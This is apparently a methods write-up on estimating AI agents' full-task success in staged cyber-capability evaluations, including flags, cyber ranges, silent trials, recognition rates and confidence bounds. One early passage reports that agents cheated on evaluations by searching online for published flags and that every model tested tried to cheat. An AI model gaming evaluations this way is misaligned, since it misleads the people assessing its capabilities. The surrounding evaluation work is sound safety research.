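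Many cybersecurity tests have a success signal built into the task. In capture-the-flag challenges, the evaluator hides a secret string, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the agent gets the points if it finds the string (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Grading is easy because a program only has to compare two pieces of text.

The agent can also tell from the flag that it has finished. In an example from the Inspect documentation, the prompt gives the flag's format in advance, a fixed prefix followed by text in curly brackets. An agent hardly has to judge whether it has succeeded once it sees such a string, and it has a good reason to keep going until then. Both e and r should be close to 1, so the success rate will be close to a.

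That makes flags a good way to measure attainment. But real computer systems don't mark valuable files with flags. Multiplying success rates from flag-based stages leaves out recognition almost as completely as having the evaluator end each trial.

An agent can also get a flag without doing the work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents searching the internet for the flags of published challenges. Every model that AISI tested for cheating in evaluations tried to cheat. Checking the state of the server therefore gives better evidence than a matching flag that the agent reached a milestone.

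### What an agent learns in The Last Ones

AISI has moved much of its work from these challenges to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In a range, the evaluator can check whether the agent achieved an effect as well as whether it found a string. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The agents seem to get no message from the evaluator when they complete a step. McFadyen and colleagues, who reused AISI's results, report that agents learned whether they had completed the whole task but got no signals of partial progress. The evaluators could count the completed steps, but the agents presumably had to judge from the output of their own commands whether they had completed each one. McFadyen and colleagues don't specify whether any step yields something like a flag, which would make its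 completion easier to recognize.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as a largely sequential path, so the results still contain some information about recognition. If an agent can't complete step 13 without building on step 12, the share of runs that get from step 12 to step 13 can't be higher than the recognition rate at step 12.

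AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts. To finish 60% of the time, an agent must pass each step at an average rate of 0.6^(1/32), or 98.4%, so its average recognition rate must be at least about that high. GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the same calculation gives 96.3%.

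McFadyen and colleagues also group the 32 steps into nine larger milestones. If the agent only has to recognize those nine, the averages fall to 94.5% and 87.5%. Ten attempts are too few for precise figures, but strong agents apparently miss few of the steps in this range.

The same calculation gives little information about models that get stuck. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. These averages don't show whether the agents couldn't do the next step or hadn't realized what the previous one had achieved.

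### A silent trial

An evaluator could measure e and r separately with a silent trial. A hidden check records when the agent first reaches the milestone and whether the milestone stays intact, but the agent is not shown the result. The Last Ones and the "answer saved" condition each use part of this design. The full design, including the saved copies and finished starting states described below, is a proposal based on reasoning, not experimental results.

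The agent starts from a prepared state and gets the goal of the whole task, worded as in a full run. Giving it the milestone as its goal would tell it what to look for. After each action, the hidden check examines the machine without leaving a trace the agent could notice. For the wallet, it might confirm that a wallet file exists and opens with the password the agent chose.

The trial continues after the agent reaches the milestone. It ends when the agent builds on the milestone, for example by requesting an address from the wallet, or when the agent declares the task finished, gives up or runs out of budget. In Inspect, the evaluator can supply a function that determines between turns whether the agent continues. That function could run the check, store the result and let the agent continue without sending it a message.

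The evaluator should log:

- when the check first succeeds, and whether it later fails
- when the agent first treats the milestone as complete, and the statement or action that shows this
- whether the milestone is intact at that point
- whether an agent that stops claims success or admits failure
- how much budget remains when the agent reaches the milestone and when the trial ends
- any message from the harness that could hint at completion.

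The log sorts the useful runs into three groups. In a recognized run, the agent reaches the milestone and moves on with it intact. In a missed run, it reaches the milestone but doesn't do this. In an early run, it declares the milestone complete before reaching it, although it would have reached it by continuing. The rates are then

e = (recognized + missed) / (recognized + missed + early)

r = recognized / (recognized + missed)

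The ten wallet runs contain three recognized, one missed and four early runs, which gives e = 4/8 and r = 3/4, as before.

If the agent starts the next stage too early, the trial should continue, because the agent may still go back and complete the milestone. The evaluator should then record the mistake without counting it against e.

The budget can change r considerably. An agent that creates the wallet with two steps left has little chance to show that it recognized this, so the trial should leave about as much budget as a full run would. A tight budget can also prevent an agent from succeeding at all. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

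### Continuing after an early "done"

If an early "done" ends the run, the evaluator can't distinguish runs 5–8, which would have reached the milestone, from run 9, which wouldn't. Assuming that all five would have reached it gives an e of 4/9, or 0.44, while assuming that none would have gives an e of 1.

When the agent declares the task finished, the evaluator can save the state of the machine, the conversation and the remaining budget. The original run ends there, and a copy continues from the saved state. The hidden check records whether the copy ever reaches the milestone. In the example, four of the five copies reach it, so e is 0.5.

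If the harness reports that the answer was incorrect when the copy continues, the agent gets the verdict that a silent trial is meant to withhold. Even a neutral request to continue may make an agent suspect that it was wrong.

One solution is to give the same reply after correct and incorrect declarations, as McFadyen and colleagues did, and continue copies of both kinds of run. Another is to rerun the agent from just before the declaration, since its actions vary between runs and it may keep working this time. If the agent is very likely to declare success at that point, most copies will do so again, so this method may need many copies.

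Copies of the correct runs also show whether an agent damages finished work when it has to continue. They could have helped explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower on PaperBench in the harness that gave it no option to end the run.

Saving and copying works well on a virtual machine, but not once the agent has sent an email or changed an account on a live website. In those cases, the evaluator could replace the outside service with a simulation or report the range of possible values for e.

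### When the agent almost never reaches the milestone

If the agent reaches the milestone in only 1 of 100 silent trials, as may happen with dangerous tasks, the evaluator must estimate r from a single run.

The evaluator could instead start the agent with the milestone already complete, without telling it. On the wallet task, the machine would already have a working wallet, and the agent would get the ordinary goal for the whole task. The evaluator would record whether the agent finds and uses the existing wallet or creates another.

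Finished states alone would give a perfect score to an agent that always assumes the work is done. The evaluator therefore also needs nearly finished states, which look similar but lack something essential. The wallet file might be damaged, for example, or the password might not open it. The matched forks in DMAIC-Bench use the same principle. Suppose two agents each start 20 trials in each kind of state:

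| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on from the finished state | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Moves on from the nearly finished state without completing it | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Agent B has a lower recognition rate on finished wallets than Agent A, 0.8 against 0.9, but it can clearly tell finished wallets from unusable ones. Agent A moves on almost as often when the wallet is unusable, so it barely responds to the wallet's state.

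The agent must be able to discover the flaw with its tools; otherwise the control measures only luck. The flaws should also vary, since an agent may notice a damaged file but not a wrong password. Mixing the two kinds of state at random keeps the agent from learning which to expect.

The error rate in nearly finished states can't replace the persistence rate, e, because these trials cover only the end of a run. The persistence rate covers the whole run, and the agent could stop too early at any point in it.

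Starting the agent from a nearly finished state can also provide more estimates of r. An agent that can't create a wallet from scratch may be able to repair one. If it does, the hidden check records that the agent has reached the milestone, and the evaluator can see whether the agent notices. This is closer to a full run than starting from a finished state, because the agent does the last part of the work itself.

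### States built by someone else

An agent that starts in a finished state has to discover what someone else did, whereas an agent in a full run has a record of its own work. This difference could make the milestone easier or harder to recognize.

A prepared machine may lack the half-finished installations that the agent's own attempt would have left. The wallet may also be in a folder where the agent wouldn't have put it, so the agent creates a second one. The evaluator would then record a missed completion, although the agent might have immediately recognized a wallet it had created itself.

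Earlier studies give indirect evidence that starting an agent from a state someone else built could increase false completions as well as missed ones. On one of Højmark and colleagues' tasks, starting from a person's solution turned an underestimate into an overestimate. In Anthropic's long coding projects, agents mistook partly built software for a finished product.

If the agent has succeeded even a few times, the evaluator can restart it from the point just after each success, with the conversation and any clutter on the machine intact. Repeated trials from the same success aren't independent, though, and the rare successes may come from unusually tidy runs. If the agent has never succeeded, a person or a stronger model could take one of its failed runs and complete only the missing part. This would keep most of the agent's history, although the agent wouldn't have made the last change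 itself.

The evaluator can also check for bias on an easier milestone that the agent often reaches alone. Suppose r is 0.80 after the agent's own work and 0.95 in states that the evaluator built. The built states then make recognition look better than it is, at least on that milestone. The bias may differ in size on a harder milestone, because results in VIGIL varied widely between simple tasks and tasks that combined them.

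It therefore makes sense to use several kinds of finished state and report r for each. If r is about the same on a tidy machine, on a cluttered one and after the agent's own work, the choice of state probably matters little. If r ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, an average would hide how much the result depends on who built the state. The more cautious figure to use when arguing that an agent can't do the full task is 0.9.

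## Adding recognition to the estimate of full-task success

An evaluator can estimate how often an agent would complete the whole task alone by multiplying the measured rates of attainment, persistence and recognition at each stage. If an agent attains each of four milestones half the time, modest recognition errors lower the estimate from 6.25% to about 2.7%. The upper bound needed for an inability argument barely changes, and a careless correction for recognition can put that bound below the true success rate.

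### From three rates to one product

An agent working alone passes a stage if the run is one that would reach the milestone (a), the agent doesn't declare it complete before then (e), and the agent then treats it as complete and moves on with it intact (r). Since e counts only runs that would reach the milestone, and r counts only runs that did reach it, the rates multiply without any further assumption:

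t = a × e × r

Here t is the stage success rate of an agent working alone. For a task with k stages, the corrected estimate is

P(full run succeeds) = t₁ × t₂ × … × tₖ

This second formula does need assumptions:

- Every successful run passes through all the milestones in order. Most of the chained estimates that Højmark and colleagues checked were too low because this was false.
- The rates at each stage come from the starting states, remaining budget and harness that the agent would have in a full run.
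- Once the agent has passed a stage, the way it did so makes no difference to its chances later.
- A failed stage ends the run, so the agent never goes back.

If a is 0.5 and both e and r are 0.9 at every stage, the conversion rate, q, is 0.81 and t is 0.405.

| Stages | Uncorrected (a only) | Corrected | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.027 | 0.43 |
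| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00012 | 0.12 |

The correction factor is q raised to the power of the number of stages, whatever the attainment rate. An agent that makes two of these judgments per stage and gets 90% of them right loses more than half its successes over four stages and almost 90% over ten.

At the last stage, r matters only if the outcome depends on the agent stopping. If an agent sets up a working Bitcoin wallet but doesn't realize it, the wallet still exists unless the agent then overwrites it. For a dangerous task, the evaluator usually cares about the result, so they can replace the last r with the share of runs in which the result survives. If the result always survives, the four-stage estimate rises from 2.7% to 3.0%. The last e stays in the estimate because an agent that stops too early leaves the work undone.

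The third assumption is doubtful for recognition, because an agent that tests its work at one stage will probably test it at the next. Suppose the agent tests everything in half of all runs, with a conversion rate of 1, and is careless in the other half, with a rate of 0.62. The average is still 0.81, but the careful runs survive every stage. The true factor over four stages is therefore (1 + 0.62⁴)/2, or 0.57, instead of 0.81⁴, or 0.43. Over ten stages it is 0.50 instead of 0.12, so the corrected estimate would be about four times too low. Starting each trial from one of the agent's own successful transcripts would fix this if the agent continues as carefully as the transcript began, because careful runs would then make up a growing share of the starting points.

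### Correcting for each loss once

How much correction a stage rate needs depends on what ended the trials and what the agent learned during them.

| How the stage trials ran | What they measured | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator ended them | a | e × r |
| The agent ended them, with one grading | a × e × r | 1 |
| The agent learned that a "done" was wrong and continued | a × r | e |
| The environment signalled success, but the agent didn't expect a signal | a × e | r |

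The pass rate in an agent-ended trial, 0.405 in the example, already includes the agent's recognition errors. Multiplying it by 0.81 would count those errors twice, giving 0.328 per stage and 1.2% over four stages, less than half the right answer.

Højmark and colleagues ran trials that the agent itself ended, so their chained estimates need no correction for recognition. On their eight-stage doubling task, the estimate was 95.2%, and 96% of full runs succeeded under strict grading. Applying a conversion rate of 0.81 from another task to each stage would have cut the estimate to 18%.

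The pass rates on that task rule out such a low conversion rate. Since a can't be higher than 1, q can't be lower than t, and the agent passed the eight stages about 99.4% of the time on average. An evaluator who has only agent-ended results can therefore still put a lower bound on q. This bound is informative when the agent usually passes, but a pass rate of 2% is compatible with almost any conversion rate.

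### Going back after a false completion

The corrected product is too low if the agent can discover a false completion and return to the earlier stage. Let f be the chance that an attempt at a stage ends in a false completion, and d the chance that the next stage exposes the mistake and the agent goes back. With one new attempt at the same success rate, the stage success rate becomes

t × (1 + f × d)

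Suppose f is 0.2 and d is 0.5. Out of 1,000 attempts at a stage, the agent passes 405 and wrongly believes it has passed another 200. Fifty of those 200 would otherwise have reached the milestone, which is what e = 0.9 means here, and the other 150 would never have reached it. During the next stage, the agent discovers 100 of the mistakes and retries the earlier stage, and about 41 of the retries succeed. This raises the stage success rate from 0.405 to about 0.446.

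The last stage has no later stage to expose its errors. If the agent can return to the first three stages but not the fourth, the estimate of full-task success rises from 2.7% to 3.6%. More returns would add little, since the stage rate would reach only 0.45 even with unlimited returns.

A value of 0.5 for d is optimistic for some kinds of work. The coding agents in FeatureArc missed an earlier error in 95% of the stages that followed a failed one. If d is 0.05, the stage success rate rises only to 0.409. For an interrupted download, d would be much higher.

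The evaluator should add this term only if the trials ended at the first false completion. A silent trial continues after such a mistake, so the measured e already includes any recovery.

A return also uses up budget that later stages need, and so does slow recognition. Suppose a full run allows 100 steps and each of four stages takes 20. An agent that keeps working for six steps after completing each of the first three stages finishes at step 98. If it keeps working for eight steps each time, it needs 104 steps and fails at the last stage. Separate 30-step trials of each stage would record four successes in both cases.

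Neither r nor the correction factor would show this loss, because the agent eventually recognized every milestone. The evaluator has to pass the remaining budget from one stage trial to the next, as Højmark and colleagues did. Giving every trial the average remainder isn't enough. If half of the runs reach the last stage with 40 steps left and half with none, the average of 20 would suggest that every run has enough steps for a 20-step stage, although half can't start it.

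### There is no standard correction factor

The household results from Chen and colleagues show how widely a correction could vary. The ratio B/W is the share of completed tasks that the agent also reported correctly. The table shows this ratio raised to the fourth power, as if each model had the same ratio at four stages in a row.

| Model | B/W | Over four stages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 0.91 |
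| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The correction would leave Gemini's estimate almost unchanged and reduce InternVL's by a factor of more than 25. These figures are only illustrative, because they come from reports at the end of household tasks and don't account for persistence.

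The factor also depends on which tasks the ratio comes from. Over four stages, Qwen3.6-27B's ratio would give a factor of 0.89 if it came from tasks where the model had to walk up to an object, and 0.08 if it came from tasks where the model also had to operate the object.

A default conversion rate would cause errors because it penalizes every stage, whether or not the agent has trouble there. Expert best-of-N, which Phuong and colleagues proposed alongside the milestone method, has the same problem. In that method, a person chooses among the agent's possible next actions, and the evaluator lowers the estimated success rate according to how far down the list the choice was. Højmark and colleagues point out that each choice multiplies the estimate by at most one half, even when the person picks the first action. Ten such choices reduce it to about 1 in 1,000, although the agent might have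 done the same thing without help. In their tests, the method underestimated success on every task, and its estimates correlated little with the true rates.

### Why the upper bound barely moves

Recognition trials are usually few, so accounting for recognition can lower the best estimate of full-task success much more than the upper bound. Suppose an agent recognizes a completed milestone in 18 of 20 trials. The best estimate of r is 0.9, but the exact one-sided 97.5% upper limit is about 0.99. If the same rate applies at four stages, including recognition lowers the best estimate of full-task success by about a third and the upper bound by about 5%.

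More trials narrow the gap slowly. With 180 recognitions in 200 trials, the upper limit is still about 0.94. If the agent never reaches a milestone in its stage trials, as is usual in an inability argument, those trials contain no information about r, so the only safe upper limit is 1.

A Bayesian calculation can hide the lack of data on recognition. If an evaluator adds e and r to the DeepMind procedure and treats all their values as equally likely, each averages one half. Over four stages, this divides the expected success rate by 256, although nobody has run a trial of recognition.

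Measuring the three rates separately also makes the limit less precise. In the invented wallet example, the counts for a, e and r were 50 of 100, 45 of 50 and 36 of 45. Using only the 36 successes in 100 gives a 97.5% upper limit of 0.46 on t. Multiplying separate limits for a, e and r gives about 0.56 at the same overall confidence, which is only slightly below the limit of 0.60 from a alone, with recognition left out. Separate measurements help explain why an agent fails, but agent-ended trials are better for bounding its success rate in a particular harness.

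### Confidence over several stages

If the limit for each of four stages is set at 97.5% confidence, each has a 2.5% chance of being too low, and the chance that at least one is too low can approach 10%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error among the limits. For 97.5% confidence in all four together, each limit needs 99.375% confidence.

Adding recognition to the estimate can weaken the upper bound on full-task success, because the permitted error must be divided among more limits. If an agent fails all ten trials at each of four milestones, dividing the permitted error among four attainment limits makes each limit 0.40, and their product is about 1 in 40. Suppose the evaluator also measures r in prepared finished states and records 18 recognitions in 20 trials for each milestone. Dividing the error evenly among eight limits raises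 each attainment limit to 0.44, while the limits on r are all above 0.99. The overall bound therefore rises to about 1 in 28, even though the 80 extra trials showed that the agent makes recognition errors.

Better methods treat the stages together. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, works with lower limits on a machine's reliability, the counterpart of upper limits on an agent's success. If a machine needs both of its components, and one has passed all six of its tests and the other all eight, the Bonferroni method gives a 90% lower limit of 0.417 on reliability, while Buehler's joint method gives 0.681.

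Buehler's method ranks the possible results in advance by how strongly they favour high reliability. Its limit is the lowest reliability at which a result at least as favourable as the observed one would have more than a 10% chance of occurring. This limit is higher than the Bonferroni limit because the Bonferroni method allows for both components being nearly as unreliable as their separate test results permit, even though two components that weak would be very unlikely to pass all 14 tests.

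For the forty failures, a joint calculation gives a much lower upper bound on full-task success than the Bonferroni limits do. The Bonferroni limits allow a success rate of 0.40 at every milestone, but at that rate the probability of forty failures in a row would be less than two in a billion. The joint calculation includes only combinations of milestone success rates that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time. Among these, the product is highest when each rate is about 8.8%, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 16,600 per complete attempt.

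The evaluator has to choose the method before seeing the results. The last calculation also assumes that the evaluator certifies nothing if even one trial succeeds. If the evaluator would have used another calculation after a success, the combined rule must be checked separately.

Li also warns that a computer search for the limit can stop too early. In the machine example, the search might stop at a reliability of 0.85 for each component, which is compatible with the results, and report the product, 0.7225. The true limit is 0.681, so reporting 0.7225 would break the procedure's 90% guarantee. For an agent, the same mistake gives an upper bound that is too low, because the search has missed a more dangerous combination of stage rates. Equal rates aren't always the worst case either. In one calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an unequal combination carried slightly more risk.

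### When a bound is too low

Leaving recognition out of the estimate sets the conversion rate, q, to 1, its maximum. If the evaluator ended the trials and the other assumptions hold, this is cautious because it can overstate the agent's chance of full-task success but can't understate it.

The bound can be too low with agent-ended trials, because the measured rate includes some recognition errors that deployment may remove. For example, a developer may add a checker, or a user may tell the agent that the program doesn't start. The table continues the four-stage example, with a = 0.5 and q = 0.81.

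| What the agent has in deployment | Stage success rate | Full-task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same harness as in agent-ended trials | 0.405 | 2.7% |
| One return after an exposed false completion | 0.446 (last stage 0.405) | 3.6% |
| A checker that removes all recognition errors | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| The same checker and one fresh attempt after each failed stage | 0.75 | 32% |

The 2.7% figure is not a ceiling in the other three cases. The evaluator-ended figure of 6.25% covers the first three cases but not the last. Setting q to 1 accounts for perfect recognition but not for extra attempts, which the evaluator has to include in the trial budget or count separately.

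An agent-ended bound may be good enough if a company offers a model only inside its own product and the evaluator tested that product. The measured recognition errors are then part of the system, although the next update may change them.

### Forty failures and the transport assumption

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state exactly what a bound from stage trials requires of a deployed agent. In their model, an attempt means one try at one milestone. They set three conditions:

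1. The agent can't skip a milestone or use another route, and a failure erases as much progress as the model says it does.
2. Every attempt uses one unit of a fixed budget.
3. After every possible history, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is no higher than the rate in the stage trials.

The history includes the agent's memory and the state of its harness. The agent may adapt and take guidance from a user, as long as its chances stay under the cap. The transport assumption is that the deployed agent meets these conditions with the rates from the stage trials.

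A cap that holds only on average is not enough. Suppose everything the agent tries works in one deployment in ten, and nothing works in the other nine. Testing each of two milestones from fresh starts would give a success rate of 10% for each, and a chained estimate of 1%. The true rate is 10%, because an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second. When stages can depend on each other in this way, staged testing has no advantage over testing the whole task. Forty failures would then rule out only success rates above about 9%, rather than those above 1 in 16,600.

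Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't discuss recognition when they set out these conditions, so applying the conditions to recognition is an inference. Rates from agent-ended trials satisfy the third condition only if nothing in deployment helps the agent recognize milestones better than it did in the trials. The condition fails if there is even one history in which a checker rejects a false "done" and the agent tries again with a better chance of success. Better recognition alone doesn't violate the condition when the rates come from evaluator-ended trials, because it can raise the success rate only as far as a. But the success rate can still exceed those rates if the agent learns something useful from the history. For example, an agent that has seen its wallet password rejected may be more likely to create a usable wallet next time than one starting from a clean machine.

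The first condition also matters for recovery. For the Gemini models' forty failures on "Implement paper", Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many single-milestone attempts an agent could make with a total chance of success of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

| What a failure erases | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| All progress, so the agent starts again | 169 by a formula, 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
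| Nothing except the attempt itself | 10 |

The lower figure is easy to check. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes, which don't have to be consecutive. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

An agent that discovers a false completion and goes back one stage keeps its earlier progress. It is closer to the second row than the first, so an evaluator who used the figure of 169 could greatly understate the risk. The difference grows with the budget. To keep the risk from a million attempts at four milestones below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 1,200 failures if every failure sent the agent back to the start, but about 16 million if the agent kept its progress.

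### What to report

For a best estimate:

1. State what ended each stage trial, what the agent learned during it, and where its starting states and budget came from.
2. If the agent ended the trials in the harness of interest, multiply the pass rates as they are. If the evaluator ended them, multiply each attainment rate by the e and r measured for that stage.
3. If nobody has measured e and r, give the uncorrected product and say so. Don't borrow a rate from another task.
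4. Include returns after false completions only if the measured e leaves them out.
5. Give an interval for the whole product, and show the corrected and uncorrected estimates side by side.

For an upper bound:

1. Use evaluator-ended trials and set q to 1.
2. Give the agent the strongest harness available and at least as much budget per attempt as it would have in deployment.
3. Before the trials, fix the number of trials, the overall confidence level and the method for combining the stages.
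4. State how many attempts the bound covers and how much progress the agent keeps after a failure.
5. List the evidence that the stage rates cap the deployment rates, including after the agent has received feedback or help.
6. If a lower bound based on measured recognition is also of interest, report it separately as a claim about one harness.
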